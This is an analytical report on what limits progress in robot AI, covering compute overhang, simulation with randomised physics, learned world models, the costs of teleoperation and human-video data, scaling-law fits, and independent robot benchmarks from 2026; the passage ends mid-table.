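Epoch AI calls the unused compute an overhang and suggests that robots could improve faster once other limits ease. On its trend line, the compute used for robot models grows about 4.5-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase would normally take about three years. If a rich new source of data appeared, robot builders could make that increase almost at once, using chips that language-model companies have already bought. The overhang could save about three years if compute were then the main limit on progress, and less if something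 else were.

For this to work, the data would have to grow too. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best way to use more compute on a language model is to enlarge the model and its data by about the same factor. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times the data. Nobody has established that ratio for robots, but without new recordings, extra compute goes into more passes over the old ones. RoboJEPA was trained for several passes over its robot recordings, which contain 6,692 hours of actions, and Zholus and colleagues judge it close to the limit of what a model can learn from them.

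Performance would also have to keep rising at model sizes nobody has tried, and the larger model would have to run fast enough to control a moving arm. Getting the chips would be easier. A hundred times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot-specific training is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2% of Grok 4's training compute and would cost about $28 million at the same rental rate.

Compute can also make up for some of the missing data by replacing practice on real robots. Engineers can use it to run a simulator, whose physics they write, or to train and run a world model, which learns from recordings how things behave.

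### Practice in simulation

A physics simulator calculates the forces on each part of a robot, updates the parts' positions to a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats. One chip can simulate thousands of robots at once, without any risk of physical damage. But a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot if, for example, it came to depend on a simulated floor with slightly more grip than the real one.

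The standard remedy is to randomise the physics. Before each trial, the computer draws a new set of physical values, ξ (xi), from chosen ranges. Floor friction might vary between 0.3 and 1.2 and body weight by 10% either way, with a few milliseconds of delay in the motors. Training then looks for the policy π (pi) with the highest average reward over all these simulated worlds:

maximise over π: E_ξ [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, ξ ) ]

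If the policy works across the whole range and the real values lie inside it, the policy should work on the real robot. A policy with memory can do better by estimating from its last few steps how slippery the floor is.

Training in simulation has worked very well for walking. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground with about 20 minutes of simulation on a single graphics chip, then transferred the policy to the real machine. Walking suits this method because the robot touches the world only at its feet, its maker knows the weight and shape of its body, and a program can vary the few numbers that account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Caution also does little harm, since a robot that lifts its feet higher than necessary still gets where it is going.

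Caution is a bigger drawback when a robot handles objects. To hold a glass between two fingertips, the robot must press on each side with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the weight of the glass and μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram glass, that is about 2.5 newtons if the glass is dry (μ = 0.6) and 7.4 newtons if it is wet (μ = 0.2). A policy trained on the whole range of friction might always press with 7.4 newtons, which could crush a paper cup. To press only as hard as necessary, the robot has to sense when the glass begins to slip, so the simulator has to model slipping accurately.

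Real friction also changes with speed, moisture, wear and the way a fingertip deforms. Randomising the numbers in an equation doesn't help much if the equation is wrong. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it bends everywhere and touches itself, so a small error at the start of a fold grows with each movement.

OpenAI used a lot of computing power to train a robot hand in simulations with randomised physics. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 2018 policy, which turned objects in the hand, and 8.6 × 10²⁰ for the 2019 policy, which manipulated a Rubik's cube. The cube policy practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, yet the real hand completed only about one in five of the hardest scrambles. In a Substack essay on language models and robots, ameliakmichael reports that robotics laboratories usually still have to add real-world data for delicate handling.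 Some companies are relying on simulation anyway. According to Epoch AI, Skild AI pretrains on massive simulations of many kinds of robot.

### Learned world models

A world model takes the current state s and an action a and draws the next state from a distribution, p(s′ | s, a). It learns this distribution from data, so nobody has to write equations for how cloth moves, for example. But the model is unreliable on anything its training data don't cover, and its errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead, because each prediction builds on the previous one.

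NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of such models that predict video. Cosmos models generated training data for GR00T-N1, an earlier NVIDIA robot model. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, about 20 times GR00T-N1's own total. Epoch AI's hundredfold gap leaves out compute used to generate data, so it understates how much compute is already used for robots.

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) further trained a later Cosmos model on 44,711 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks. The videos contain no motor commands, so the researchers added a second network that compresses the change between two successive frames into a few numbers. This network is trained to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and those numbers, so the numbers must describe what moved, and the world model can use them in place of motor commands. The world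 model then learns what a particular robot's commands do from a smaller set of that robot's recordings. It predicts about 11 frames a second for more than a minute, fast enough for engineers to test a policy without a robot. 1X, which makes humanoids, claims that scores in its own world model correlate highly with real-world scores. If that is correct, companies could do much of their testing on computers instead of robots.

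In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned a video model into the policy itself. Their 14-billion-parameter model, DreamZero, started as Wan, a video generator that anyone can download. It predicts the next moments of video together with the movements that would produce them. It can learn what should happen next from ordinary video, so it has less to learn from robot data. On new tasks in new places, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading robot models built on vision-language models. It adapted to another robot with 30 minutes of that robot's data. Ye and colleagues also found that larger video models made better policies.

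DreamZero thus uses more compute so that it needs less robot data. NVIDIA estimates 5.1 × 10²² FLOP for a model of this kind, including its video training, and 6.9 × 10²¹ for a small robot model trained from scratch on text, pictures and robot data. The evidence that the extra compute helps is early, and much of it comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. But in April 2026 DreamZero scored 1750 on RoboArena, a public test on real robots, against 1622 for π0.5, a leading model from the start-up Physical Intelligence. If these scores work like chess ratings, DreamZero would win about two in three comparisons with π0.5.

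RoboJEPA gives a better measure of what extra compute buys, because Zholus and colleagues trained one design at sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. A fixed encoder turns each camera image into a grid of numbers that describes its contents, and RoboJEPA predicts how those numbers will change when the robot moves. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The planner tries many sequences of actions inside the model, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, carries out the first action and plans again. The prediction error, L, follows a fitted law:

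L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ·ln C)

C is the training compute, and E is the error that more compute can't remove. When γ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law. Zholus and colleagues fitted this formula and three others to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked the predictions on models with 4 and 8 billion. For real-robot recordings, this law's predictions were off by 0.0006 and the ordinary power law's by 0.0020. The fit is close, but they chose this law because it did best on the two larger sizes, so those models are not a fully independent test.

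The fitted law implies diminishing returns. For real-robot recordings, E is 0.218, A is 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α is 1.91 and γ is 0.02308. With these values, going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the error by roughly 5%, from 0.234 to 0.223. The next tenfold increase would lower it by only about 2%, because 0.223 is already close to E. Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to need more, and more varied, data.

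More compute gave RoboJEPA models new abilities in a simulated kitchen. They began to reach a chosen position at about 10²⁰ FLOP, to do so while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰, and to push an object towards a target at about 10²². But when the arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones. Results began to improve steadily with compute only after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, with some sharper images. The change also lowered E. With an older encoder, scaling had not produced predictable gains at all. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* similarly finds that such gains depend heavily on how a model encodes its input.

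On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 60%, 30% and 21%. Both models fall far short of the 95% success rate that a useful kitchen robot would need.

### What robots gain from language models

Robot builders already reuse small vision-language models. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion, according to ameliakmichael, who argues that such models already recognise objects and interpret commands well enough, so a better one adds little to how the robot moves. Ye and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because its vision-language model recognises her and it learned to move things from its robot data. The same kind of robot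 fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data didn't include that skill. NVIDIA cites a comparison in which robots did better with a vision-language model than without one, but the model's general ability poorly predicted the robot's performance.

Spending on video generators seems to help robots more directly. In 2023, researchers built a robot policy called UniPi on a video generator, but they had to train the generator themselves. NVIDIA estimates that this took 1.67 × 10²³ FLOP, more than most robotics laboratories could afford. The approach became popular only after companies released strong video models that anyone could adapt. This is one of the clearer cases of general AI spending bringing robots forward, although robot datasets also grew and methods for generating movements improved in those years. Video models still make odd mistakes. When NVIDIA's researchers asked Google's Veo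 3.1 to show a robot arm pushing down a toaster lever, the arm moved plausibly, but the lever didn't go all the way down and the gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

Frontier models can also plan while other software moves the robot. Google's PaLM-SayCan worked this way in 2022, using a language model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a plan can't succeed if the robot lacks the skills to carry it out. If a task has ten steps and the robot manages each of them 90% of the time, even a perfect plan succeeds only 35% of the time. If the planner detects each failure and the robot can retry each step once, the plan succeeds 90% of the time. A better planner could therefore help a good deal with mistakes the robot can undo, such as dropping a sock, but much less with those it can't, such as breaking a glass.

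Researchers are building robot agents on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that painted the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the title of a paper cited in *Open-HumanWAM (2026)*, such agents achieved a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens (word-pieces).

ameliakmichael considers the link between frontier models and robots weak today but thinks it could strengthen quickly. A sufficiently capable model might build far more realistic simulators, infer the missing actions in existing video, or invent better training methods. Robotics companies could then skip much of the data collection they now pay for, and forecasts from robot scaling laws would be too slow. On this view, spending on language models could do little for robots for years and then a lot at once. The essay also offers a reason for doubt: coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically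 sped up robotics. Robots may simply need data that only real machines can provide.

### Reaction time

A language model can take a minute to answer, but a robot may have to react much faster. A glass that slips off a kitchen counter hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Robot models usually produce a short burst of movements at a time. NVIDIA reports that π0.5 takes about 0.19 seconds per burst, while models that generate video as they go take 0.59 to 0.8 seconds. DreamZero produces about seven bursts a second, but each would have taken more than five seconds before its builders made it 38 times faster. RoboJEPA needs several seconds to plan, even with the robot connected to a cluster of chips.

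Engineers get around some of this by dividing the work. A small controller adjusts the joints hundreds or thousands of times a second, which a humanoid needs to stay upright, while a larger model selects the next action. This works less well when only the larger model can detect a problem.

Software can also become more efficient. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains (2026)* describes a way to cut the operations needed for each burst in a model called MolmoBot by 36%, from 11.93 trillion to 7.64 trillion, partly by skipping layers whose output goes unused. But if a hundredfold rise in training compute made the model ten times larger, each burst would need about ten times as many operations.

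Larger models could run on remote chips, but this would add network delays and a running cost for every robot. Although a company pays for training once and can share the trained model among all its robots, each robot needs its own computing power while it works. At $3 an hour per chip, a robot that kept eight chips busy would cost $24 an hour in computing alone, more than many cleaners earn.

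## What more robot data costs and what it buys

Spare chips help only if there is data to train on. Language-model companies began with trillions of words that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot actions exists. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the hands went but not how hard they squeezed. Factory robots log their movements, but these are the same few motions repeated millions of times. Anyone who wants data on varied physical work therefore has to produce it.

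In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the gap between robot data and language data at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. Reading 15 trillion word-pieces, or about 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without sleep would take nearly 90,000 years, which is close to his figure. A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, while Physical Intelligence trained π0 in 2024 on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether an hour of movement teaches a robot as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model. Goldberg proposes selling robots that conventional engineering has already made useful and letting them collect data while they work.

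### Four ways to record a task

Teleoperation records camera images together with the commands that moved the robot's joints, and those commands are exactly what a robot model has to produce. But *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report on a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes teleoperation as slow, costly and tied to hardware, with recordings that cover a narrow range of tasks and places. The start-up Generalist says operators work slowly because they can't feel what the robot touches, see poorly and have to cope with delays.

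With a hand-held gripper, people can record training data without a robot. The person holds a copy of the robot's two-fingered gripper, fitted with a camera, and does the task directly. The recording includes the gripper's path and how far it opened, but not the robot's arm, which may not reach where a human arm can, and usually not the force of the grip. Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. A vision-language model wrote descriptions for all of them in about two weeks, a job that would otherwise have needed a large staff.

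Recording egocentric video takes only a head-mounted camera. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a robot-learning newsletter by topicqueue, mentions an open design for a head-mounted recorder with parts costing under $200. The video contains no motor commands or forces, which Peike Li, on a personal blog, considers the scarce part of robot data. Software has to estimate the hand movements from the images, and much of the footage is useless. *Open-HumanWAM* started with 104,289 hours and kept 50,000 after removing stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nobody was doing anything.

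Robots working for customers record their own commands and failures. A thousand robots working ten hours a day for 300 days would produce three million hours of recordings a year. But a laundry robot does much the same thing every hour, and customers won't pay for a robot that can't yet do the job.

Companies rarely publish their cost per hour of data, so the costs below are illustrative estimates. They assume that labour costs $25 an hour, half of the paid time yields usable recordings, and a $20,000 two-armed robot lasts for 4,000 recorded hours. For egocentric video, the low estimate assumes that someone already doing a job gets an extra $5 an hour to wear a camera, and the high estimate assumes that a company hires people specifically to record video. Lower wages would reduce all of these estimates.

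| Method | What it records | What it misses | Cost of a usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images and the robot's own commands | Natural speed, variety of places | about $55 |
| Hand-held gripper | The gripper's path and opening, close-up images | The robot's arm, usually force | about $50 |
| Egocentric video | Both hands at work in ordinary places | Commands, force, hidden fingers | $10 to $50 |
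| Robots at work | The robot's own commands, successes and failures | Tasks the robot can't do yet | little extra once customers pay |

The robot is a small part of the cost of teleoperation. A hand-held gripper saves money mainly because people can record more demonstrations per hour with it.

Closing Goldberg's gap by teleoperation would cost about $48 billion at $55 an hour, less than a quarter of the four big technology companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. It would also take about 880,000 full-time operators a year. The money is available, but no company could hire and equip that many people quickly, and trying to would bring severe adjustment costs of the kind that weakened the NIH doubling.

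### From 350 hours to a million

DROID, a public dataset from March 2024, took 13 institutions a year to collect and holds 350 hours of teleoperation. The largest collections are now thousands of times bigger. Generalist trained the model in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* on 270,000 hours of data, and *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) presents a million hours of first-person and third-person video.

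| Date | Dataset or model | Hours | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | DROID | 350 | Teleoperation |
| October 2024 | π0 | about 10,000 | Teleoperation |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | Devices worn by people |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | over 500,000 | Devices worn by people |
| May 2026 | HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Video of people |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | Egocentric video |

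The largest training sets grew a hundredfold in the 22 months between π0 and DYNA-2, and nearly all of that growth came from recording people. Published robot data grew much more slowly. The largest robot collection in *Open-HumanWAM* has 14,600 hours, Xiaomi collected about 7,200 hours on its own robots, and the Chinese retailer JD used just over 8,000, according to topicqueue. Some companies probably have more that they haven't published.

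Spending more also speeds up collection only up to a point. In November 2025 Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week and said the pace was accelerating. Five months later its total had passed half a million hours. If it had only just passed that mark, it had added an average of a little under 11,000 hours a week since November.

### What ten times as much data buys

In the broadest survey of the question, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson combined results from 327 papers. They found that robot performance improves with data, model size and compute along a power law, as language models do, but notably faster. The difference in speed is uncertain because language researchers mostly measure prediction error, while robotics papers often count failed attempts, and a small fall in prediction error can produce a large fall in failures. Papers in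 which more data didn't help are also less likely to be published.

Controlled studies, in which researchers train the same model on more and more data, give cleaner evidence. Each model in the table below trained on recordings of people and then, more briefly, on robot demonstrations. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in data.

| Study | Hours of human data | Test | Result | Gain per tenfold |
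|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 | 5 tasks, real robot | 30% to 71% average completion | 32 points |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 | 4 tasks, real robot, unfamiliar rooms | 53% to 75% success | 24 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 | 50 simulated tasks, unfamiliar scenes | 49.1% to 73.2% success | 9 points |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 14 tasks, real robots | 20% to 53% average score | 11 points |

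More data helped in every study. The gains from each tenfold increase in data aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and two of the tests give credit for partly finished work. These gains were smallest over the two widest ranges of data, which is a reason not to assume that steep gains over a narrow range will continue.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, tested robots with human-like hands on jobs such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The models' error in predicting human hand movements, L, fell almost exactly in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of data, D, and robot performance tracked this error closely. But the published formula, L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D), can't be right as written, because it gives an error of zero at about 3,000 hours and a negative one at 20,000, and a squared error can't be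 negative. The formula was probably meant to use base-10 logarithms, which would give 0.015 at 1,000 hours and about 0.011 at 20,000. The robot results don't depend on the formula.

In Xiaomi's tests, the first hours of gripper recordings helped more than later ones. Its model succeeded in 26% of attempts without the recordings and in 53% with 2,500 hours of them. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 points. Xiaomi ran this comparison on only a fifth of its data because its compute budget was limited, so at least one robot builder could have used more of its data if it had had more chips.

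### More places or more hours

The best evidence on what kind of data to buy comes from a study by Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. For two fairly simple tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon, for perhaps $500 in wages, to reach about 90% success in unfamiliar places.

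A formula from survey statistics shows why repetition is worth so little. If N places each supply m demonstrations, and any two from the same place have correlation ρ (rho), then the whole set is worth about as many independent demonstrations as

n = N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, fifty demonstrations from one kitchen are worth about two independent ones, and a million would still be worth only two. One demonstration from each of fifty kitchens is worth fifty. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it's only a guide for training a robot, but it gives the same pattern that Lin and colleagues found.

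*Open-HumanWAM* reports a similar effect for human video. It compares two series of datasets that end with the same 5,000-hour set. In the first, the 100-hour set covered only 62 tasks and larger sets added new ones. In the second, every set covered the same 2,288 tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* emphasises that success rose more steeply in the first series, but since both ended with the same set, the first must have started lower. The fitted slopes imply that 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks gave about 8 points more success in unfamiliar scenes than 100 hours spread over 62, so a buyer with a small budget should cover many tasks from the start.

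### How far human data can replace robot data

When the same researchers compared equal amounts of human and robot recordings, the human recordings gave better results at 500 hours and above. A thousand hours of human video led to 48.2% success in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for 5,000 hours of robot data. The human recordings were probably more useful because they were more varied, as people with cameras work in many more places than robots do. The robot recordings came from only two or three collections, so a more varied set might have done better.

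Human video can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed for a new task. A model trained first on 5,000 hours of human video and then on five demonstrations per task did better in unfamiliar scenes than a model trained on fifty demonstrations per task and no human video. Whether this saves money depends on the number of tasks. At the costs assumed above, the video would cost between $50,000 and $250,000. If a demonstration takes two minutes, skipping 45 of them saves about $80 per task. A company would have to teach its robots at least 600 tasks, and perhaps 3,000, before the saved demonstrations alone covered the cost of the video. A company with only a few tasks would spend less by recording more demonstrations.

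However, video alone isn't enough. With 1,000 hours of video and no estimates of hand movement, success in unfamiliar scenes stayed near 13%. Adding those estimates for half of the footage raised success to 34.8%. When Zheng and colleagues kept the wrist movements but removed the finger movements, their robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

Robot data may also determine how much a model can learn from people. Earlier methods usually needed some manual conversion, such as masking out parts of the picture or using software to replace human hands with robot ones. Physical Intelligence instead treated people as one more type of robot, with their hand positions as the actions, to test whether scale alone would let models learn from human data. It did, but only for models that had already trained on a wide range of robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* added 45,900 hours of human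 data to 14,600 hours of robot data, roughly quadrupling the total, and average success on 20 real-robot tasks without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5%.

### What Generalist and Dyna claim

The largest datasets belong to companies that test their own models. In its GEN-0 report, Generalist fits the error on a task to L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for that task. More data lowered the error on all 16 sets of tasks and raised success on real robots. Models with a billion parameters levelled off early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, so benefiting from more data also requires more compute. Generalist reached its highest success rates, up to 99%, only when it combined its full dataset with more than 550 hours of recordings of the particular tasks.

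The company's next model, GEN-1, needed about one hour of robot data for each task it mastered. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the three tasks for which it publishes comparisons: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also folded 200 boxes in a row. But the data only about doubled between the two models, and Generalist also changed the training methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 64% to 99% came from the extra data. All of these figures come from the company's own tests, and it acknowledges that other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

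Dyna Robotics claims that DYNA-2 improves smoothly with every added hour of human data, without reaching a plateau. Outsiders can check little of this because, as topicqueue points out, the company has released no model, code or data and designed, ran and scored the tests itself. However, 27 of the 39 tasks on which it measured the model's predictions come from a public dataset, so others could repeat part of the work. JD reports a similar result over a narrower range, from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. This makes Dyna's claim more believable, though JD also did its own testing.

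Dyna's numbers contain a puzzle. The company's technical report fits the error in predicting human movements to

E = 0.0691 · D^(−0.0184)

where D is the number of hours. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.0184), or 0.96, a cut of about 4%. Three tenfold steps, from a thousand hours to a million, cut it by only 12%. Yet after further training on robot data, the average task score rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% over the same steps.

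Part of the explanation is that small gains on each movement compound over a long task. If a task takes 30 movements and the success rate of each rises from 95% to 98%, the success rate of the whole task rises from 21% to 55%. The average error also includes long stretches of easy movement and differences between people that no model could predict, which hide improvement at the moments that matter. The share of Dyna's predictions that fell within a tight margin rose by about half.

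The average can also overstate how widely performance improved. In one of the 14 tasks, the robot turns a key in a lockbox. It never succeeded with up to 100,000 hours of data, then succeeded 90% of the time with a million. If all tasks count equally, this one contributed about 6.4 of the 8 points that the average gained in that last step, and the other 13 gained an average of only about 2 points each. The error in predicting the movements of robots absent from the training data fell by just 6% in the same step, after falling 29% in the step before. Four measurements are too few to show whether progress is reaching a plateau.

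Dyna's most useful result may be its comparison of DYNA-2 with its predecessor at customer sites new to both models. DYNA-2 passed 87% of quality checks there, and the older model passed 46%. In Dyna's own rooms, both passed nearly every time. People who work at the customer sites did the grading, but Dyna reported the results.

### The price of 95%

The longer of two data series in *Open-HumanWAM* allows a rough price for a reliable robot. Success in unfamiliar scenes rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 73.2% with 50,000, a 500-fold increase. That is 24.1 points over 2.7 tenfold steps, or 8.9 points a step. Reaching 95% takes another 21.8 points, or 2.44 steps:

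50,000 × 10^2.44 ≈ 14 million hours

This would cost $140 million to $700 million at $10 to $50 an hour. A start-up that raised $500 million, as Genesis AI did, could cover most of even the higher price. Recording 10,000 hours a week would take 27 years. But the largest datasets already hold a million hours, and they will reach 14 million in about 13 months if they keep growing tenfold every 11 months. In that case, even if a company could buy all the hours at once, it would bring the robot forward by only about a year.

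The calculation extends the line too far to be trusted. The same models succeeded between 87.4% and 89.0% of the time in familiar scenes, regardless of how much human video they were trained on. The line passes 89% at about 3 million hours, and beyond that point it predicts that a robot will do better in strange surroundings than in the ones it trained in. Beyond about 50 million hours, it predicts a success rate above 100%.

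Small changes to the fit also change the estimate a lot. Fitting only the last tenfold step, from 5,000 to 50,000 hours, gives about 5 million hours, while fitting only the earlier part of the series gives 30 million. The existing data can't show which shape of curve is right, but one that levels off as it nears 100% is more realistic, because the last failures are usually the hardest to remove. The standard version is a straight line in the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Drawn through the same two endpoints, it reaches 95% at about 5 billion hours, which would cost between $54 billion and $270 billion.

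The test was also easy, because "unfamiliar" meant only new backgrounds and tabletop textures in a simulator. When the researchers also varied the lighting, table height and clutter, success rose from 21.5% to only 42.9% over the same range. Extending that trend in a straight line to 95% would take about 190 billion hours, nearly a full day of recording from every person alive. Engineers would instead vary the robot demonstrations, let the robot practise or use a better model, and each of those could shift the whole line. Reliability above 95% raises further problems, which belong in the discussion of hardware and physical trials.

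### Is data still the limit?

A heading in Generalist's GEN-0 report reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* takes the opposite view. In its tests, more data reduced prediction error more than larger models did, so its team considers the amount of data the main bottleneck. The disagreement is partly about what "limited" means. A company with thousands of recording devices can obtain nearly as many hours as it can pay for, and in that sense data no longer limits it. But extra hours still seem useful to Generalist, which was still expanding its collection and half a year later credited more data with part of GEN-1's success.

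A stronger objection is that hours are a poor measure of data. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, nearly all almost identical to the one before, and a worker who packs phones all day repeats the same few movements hundreds of times. Generalist seems to agree, since it found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. If its 270,000 hours are mostly repeated work, the company could have more data than it can use and still lack examples of the situations where its robots fail.

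A lower prediction error also may not produce a better robot. Researchers measure the error on recordings of people doing the task properly. A robot that makes a small mistake ends up in a slightly different situation, for which it has fewer examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Even a model that goes wrong on one step in a thousand will leave the recorded path at least once in 63% of thousand-step tasks, and recordings of successful work contain few examples of how to return to it.

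Zheng and colleagues changed only the amount of data and found that lower prediction error reliably meant a better robot. Prediction error can be misleading when the kind of data also changes. When Dyna added ordinary video to 50,000 hours of data with hand movements, its model became about 4% worse at predicting people, but its error on unfamiliar robots fell by two thirds. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets using two measures. On practical applications, the dataset with the worst prediction error scored best on the other measure, which checks whether a model's proposed movements stay close to ones a person might make.

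The case that data still limits robots is therefore stronger than Generalist's heading suggests, but the kind of data in short supply has changed. In 2024, robot builders lacked recordings of any kind. Now they can buy recordings of people by the hundred thousand hours, and each tenfold increase has brought a measurable gain. Recordings that include contact forces, rare situations or robots recovering from their own mistakes remain much harder to buy. A camera on a worker's head doesn't capture how hard the fingers press, and a robot's mistakes can be recorded only when it attempts a task.

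## Reliability, hardware and the time physical trials take

A robot makes mistakes it can learn from only when somebody puts it to work, and so far robots do few jobs well enough to stay in use. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best robot they found in February 2026 for each of 14 tasks. Their five-level scale runs from robots that have managed only fragments of the task to robots that do it commercially and meet the industry's safety and quality standards.

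| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting keys and other small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
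| Production deployment | Picking warehouse items of varied weight and fragility, inspecting things underwater |

Robots that travel are ahead of robots that handle things because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 cm off course in a hallway, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. Warehouse picking works because engineers can arrange the building around the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but this matters less because they can work 20 hours a day, and few owners mind if the laundry is slow while they are out.

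Rivière and Denain see the main obstacle as transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection, but towels vary little. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a door with a key, but the company didn't show it opening any other door. Homes keep changing, so a household robot would need to handle new objects, such as pans, without being retrained.

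### Independent tests later in 2026

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (*RoboColosseum*, 2026) tested eight AI systems between 17 September and 28 October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. An evaluator made up a task from whatever was at hand, then ran two systems on it in turn without knowing which was which. In 5,699 such comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories of task. Success was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest. In *The One Nine Thesis*, the commentator Rintamaki had thought that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026.

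Results were far better when the researchers gave five robot models 100 demonstrations of each test task, recorded in the same place with the same robot. The best model averaged 82% on a low-cost arm, 84% on a research-grade arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. These tasks were different from the improvised ones, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole gap. At two minutes each and $55 an hour, 100 demonstrations cost about $180, so a company that knows exactly what it wants a robot to do, and where, can already make it fairly reliable for little money.

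This doesn't work for every task. In *RoboDojo* (2026), ten robot models also trained on 100 demonstrations per task, then attempted 18 deliberately difficult ones. The best, π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and never inserted a charger. In the benchmark's simulated tests, new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects cut its score from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index. Both averages depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose, so the similarity between that failure rate and π0.5's means little.

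Nguyen and colleagues also found stronger evidence that general AI spending benefits robotics. Three of the eight systems they tested were frontier models that nobody had trained on the test robots' data. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 percentage points further through a task than the specialised robot models it was compared with, and GPT-6 Astra got 11 points further. Grok 4.7 did 7.5 points worse than the models it was compared with.

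### The cost of precision

Inserting a charger is harder than stacking bowls partly because it leaves less room for error. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how much data a tight tolerance costs. They simulated a robot arm pushing a square peg into a hole, stacking slender blocks, and rolling a ball to a target. They always used the same kind of learning method, which imitates demonstrations, and varied the tolerance and the number of demonstrations, N. At each tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of N:

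log(1 − s) = a·log N + b

Here s is the success rate, and a and b are fitted constants. When the peg has 10 mm of clearance, a is −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.72), or about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm, a is −0.19, and halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.19), or about 38 times as many.

A second law gives the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate when the clearance is P millimetres:

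log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constant c is the limit of the whole system. As P approaches c, the fraction and the amount of data both grow without bound. For the peg, c is 2.35 mm. At 90% success, m is 28.62 and n is 7.42, with logarithms to base 2 (the usual base in which the two laws' published constants roughly agree).

| Clearance | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
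|---|---|---|
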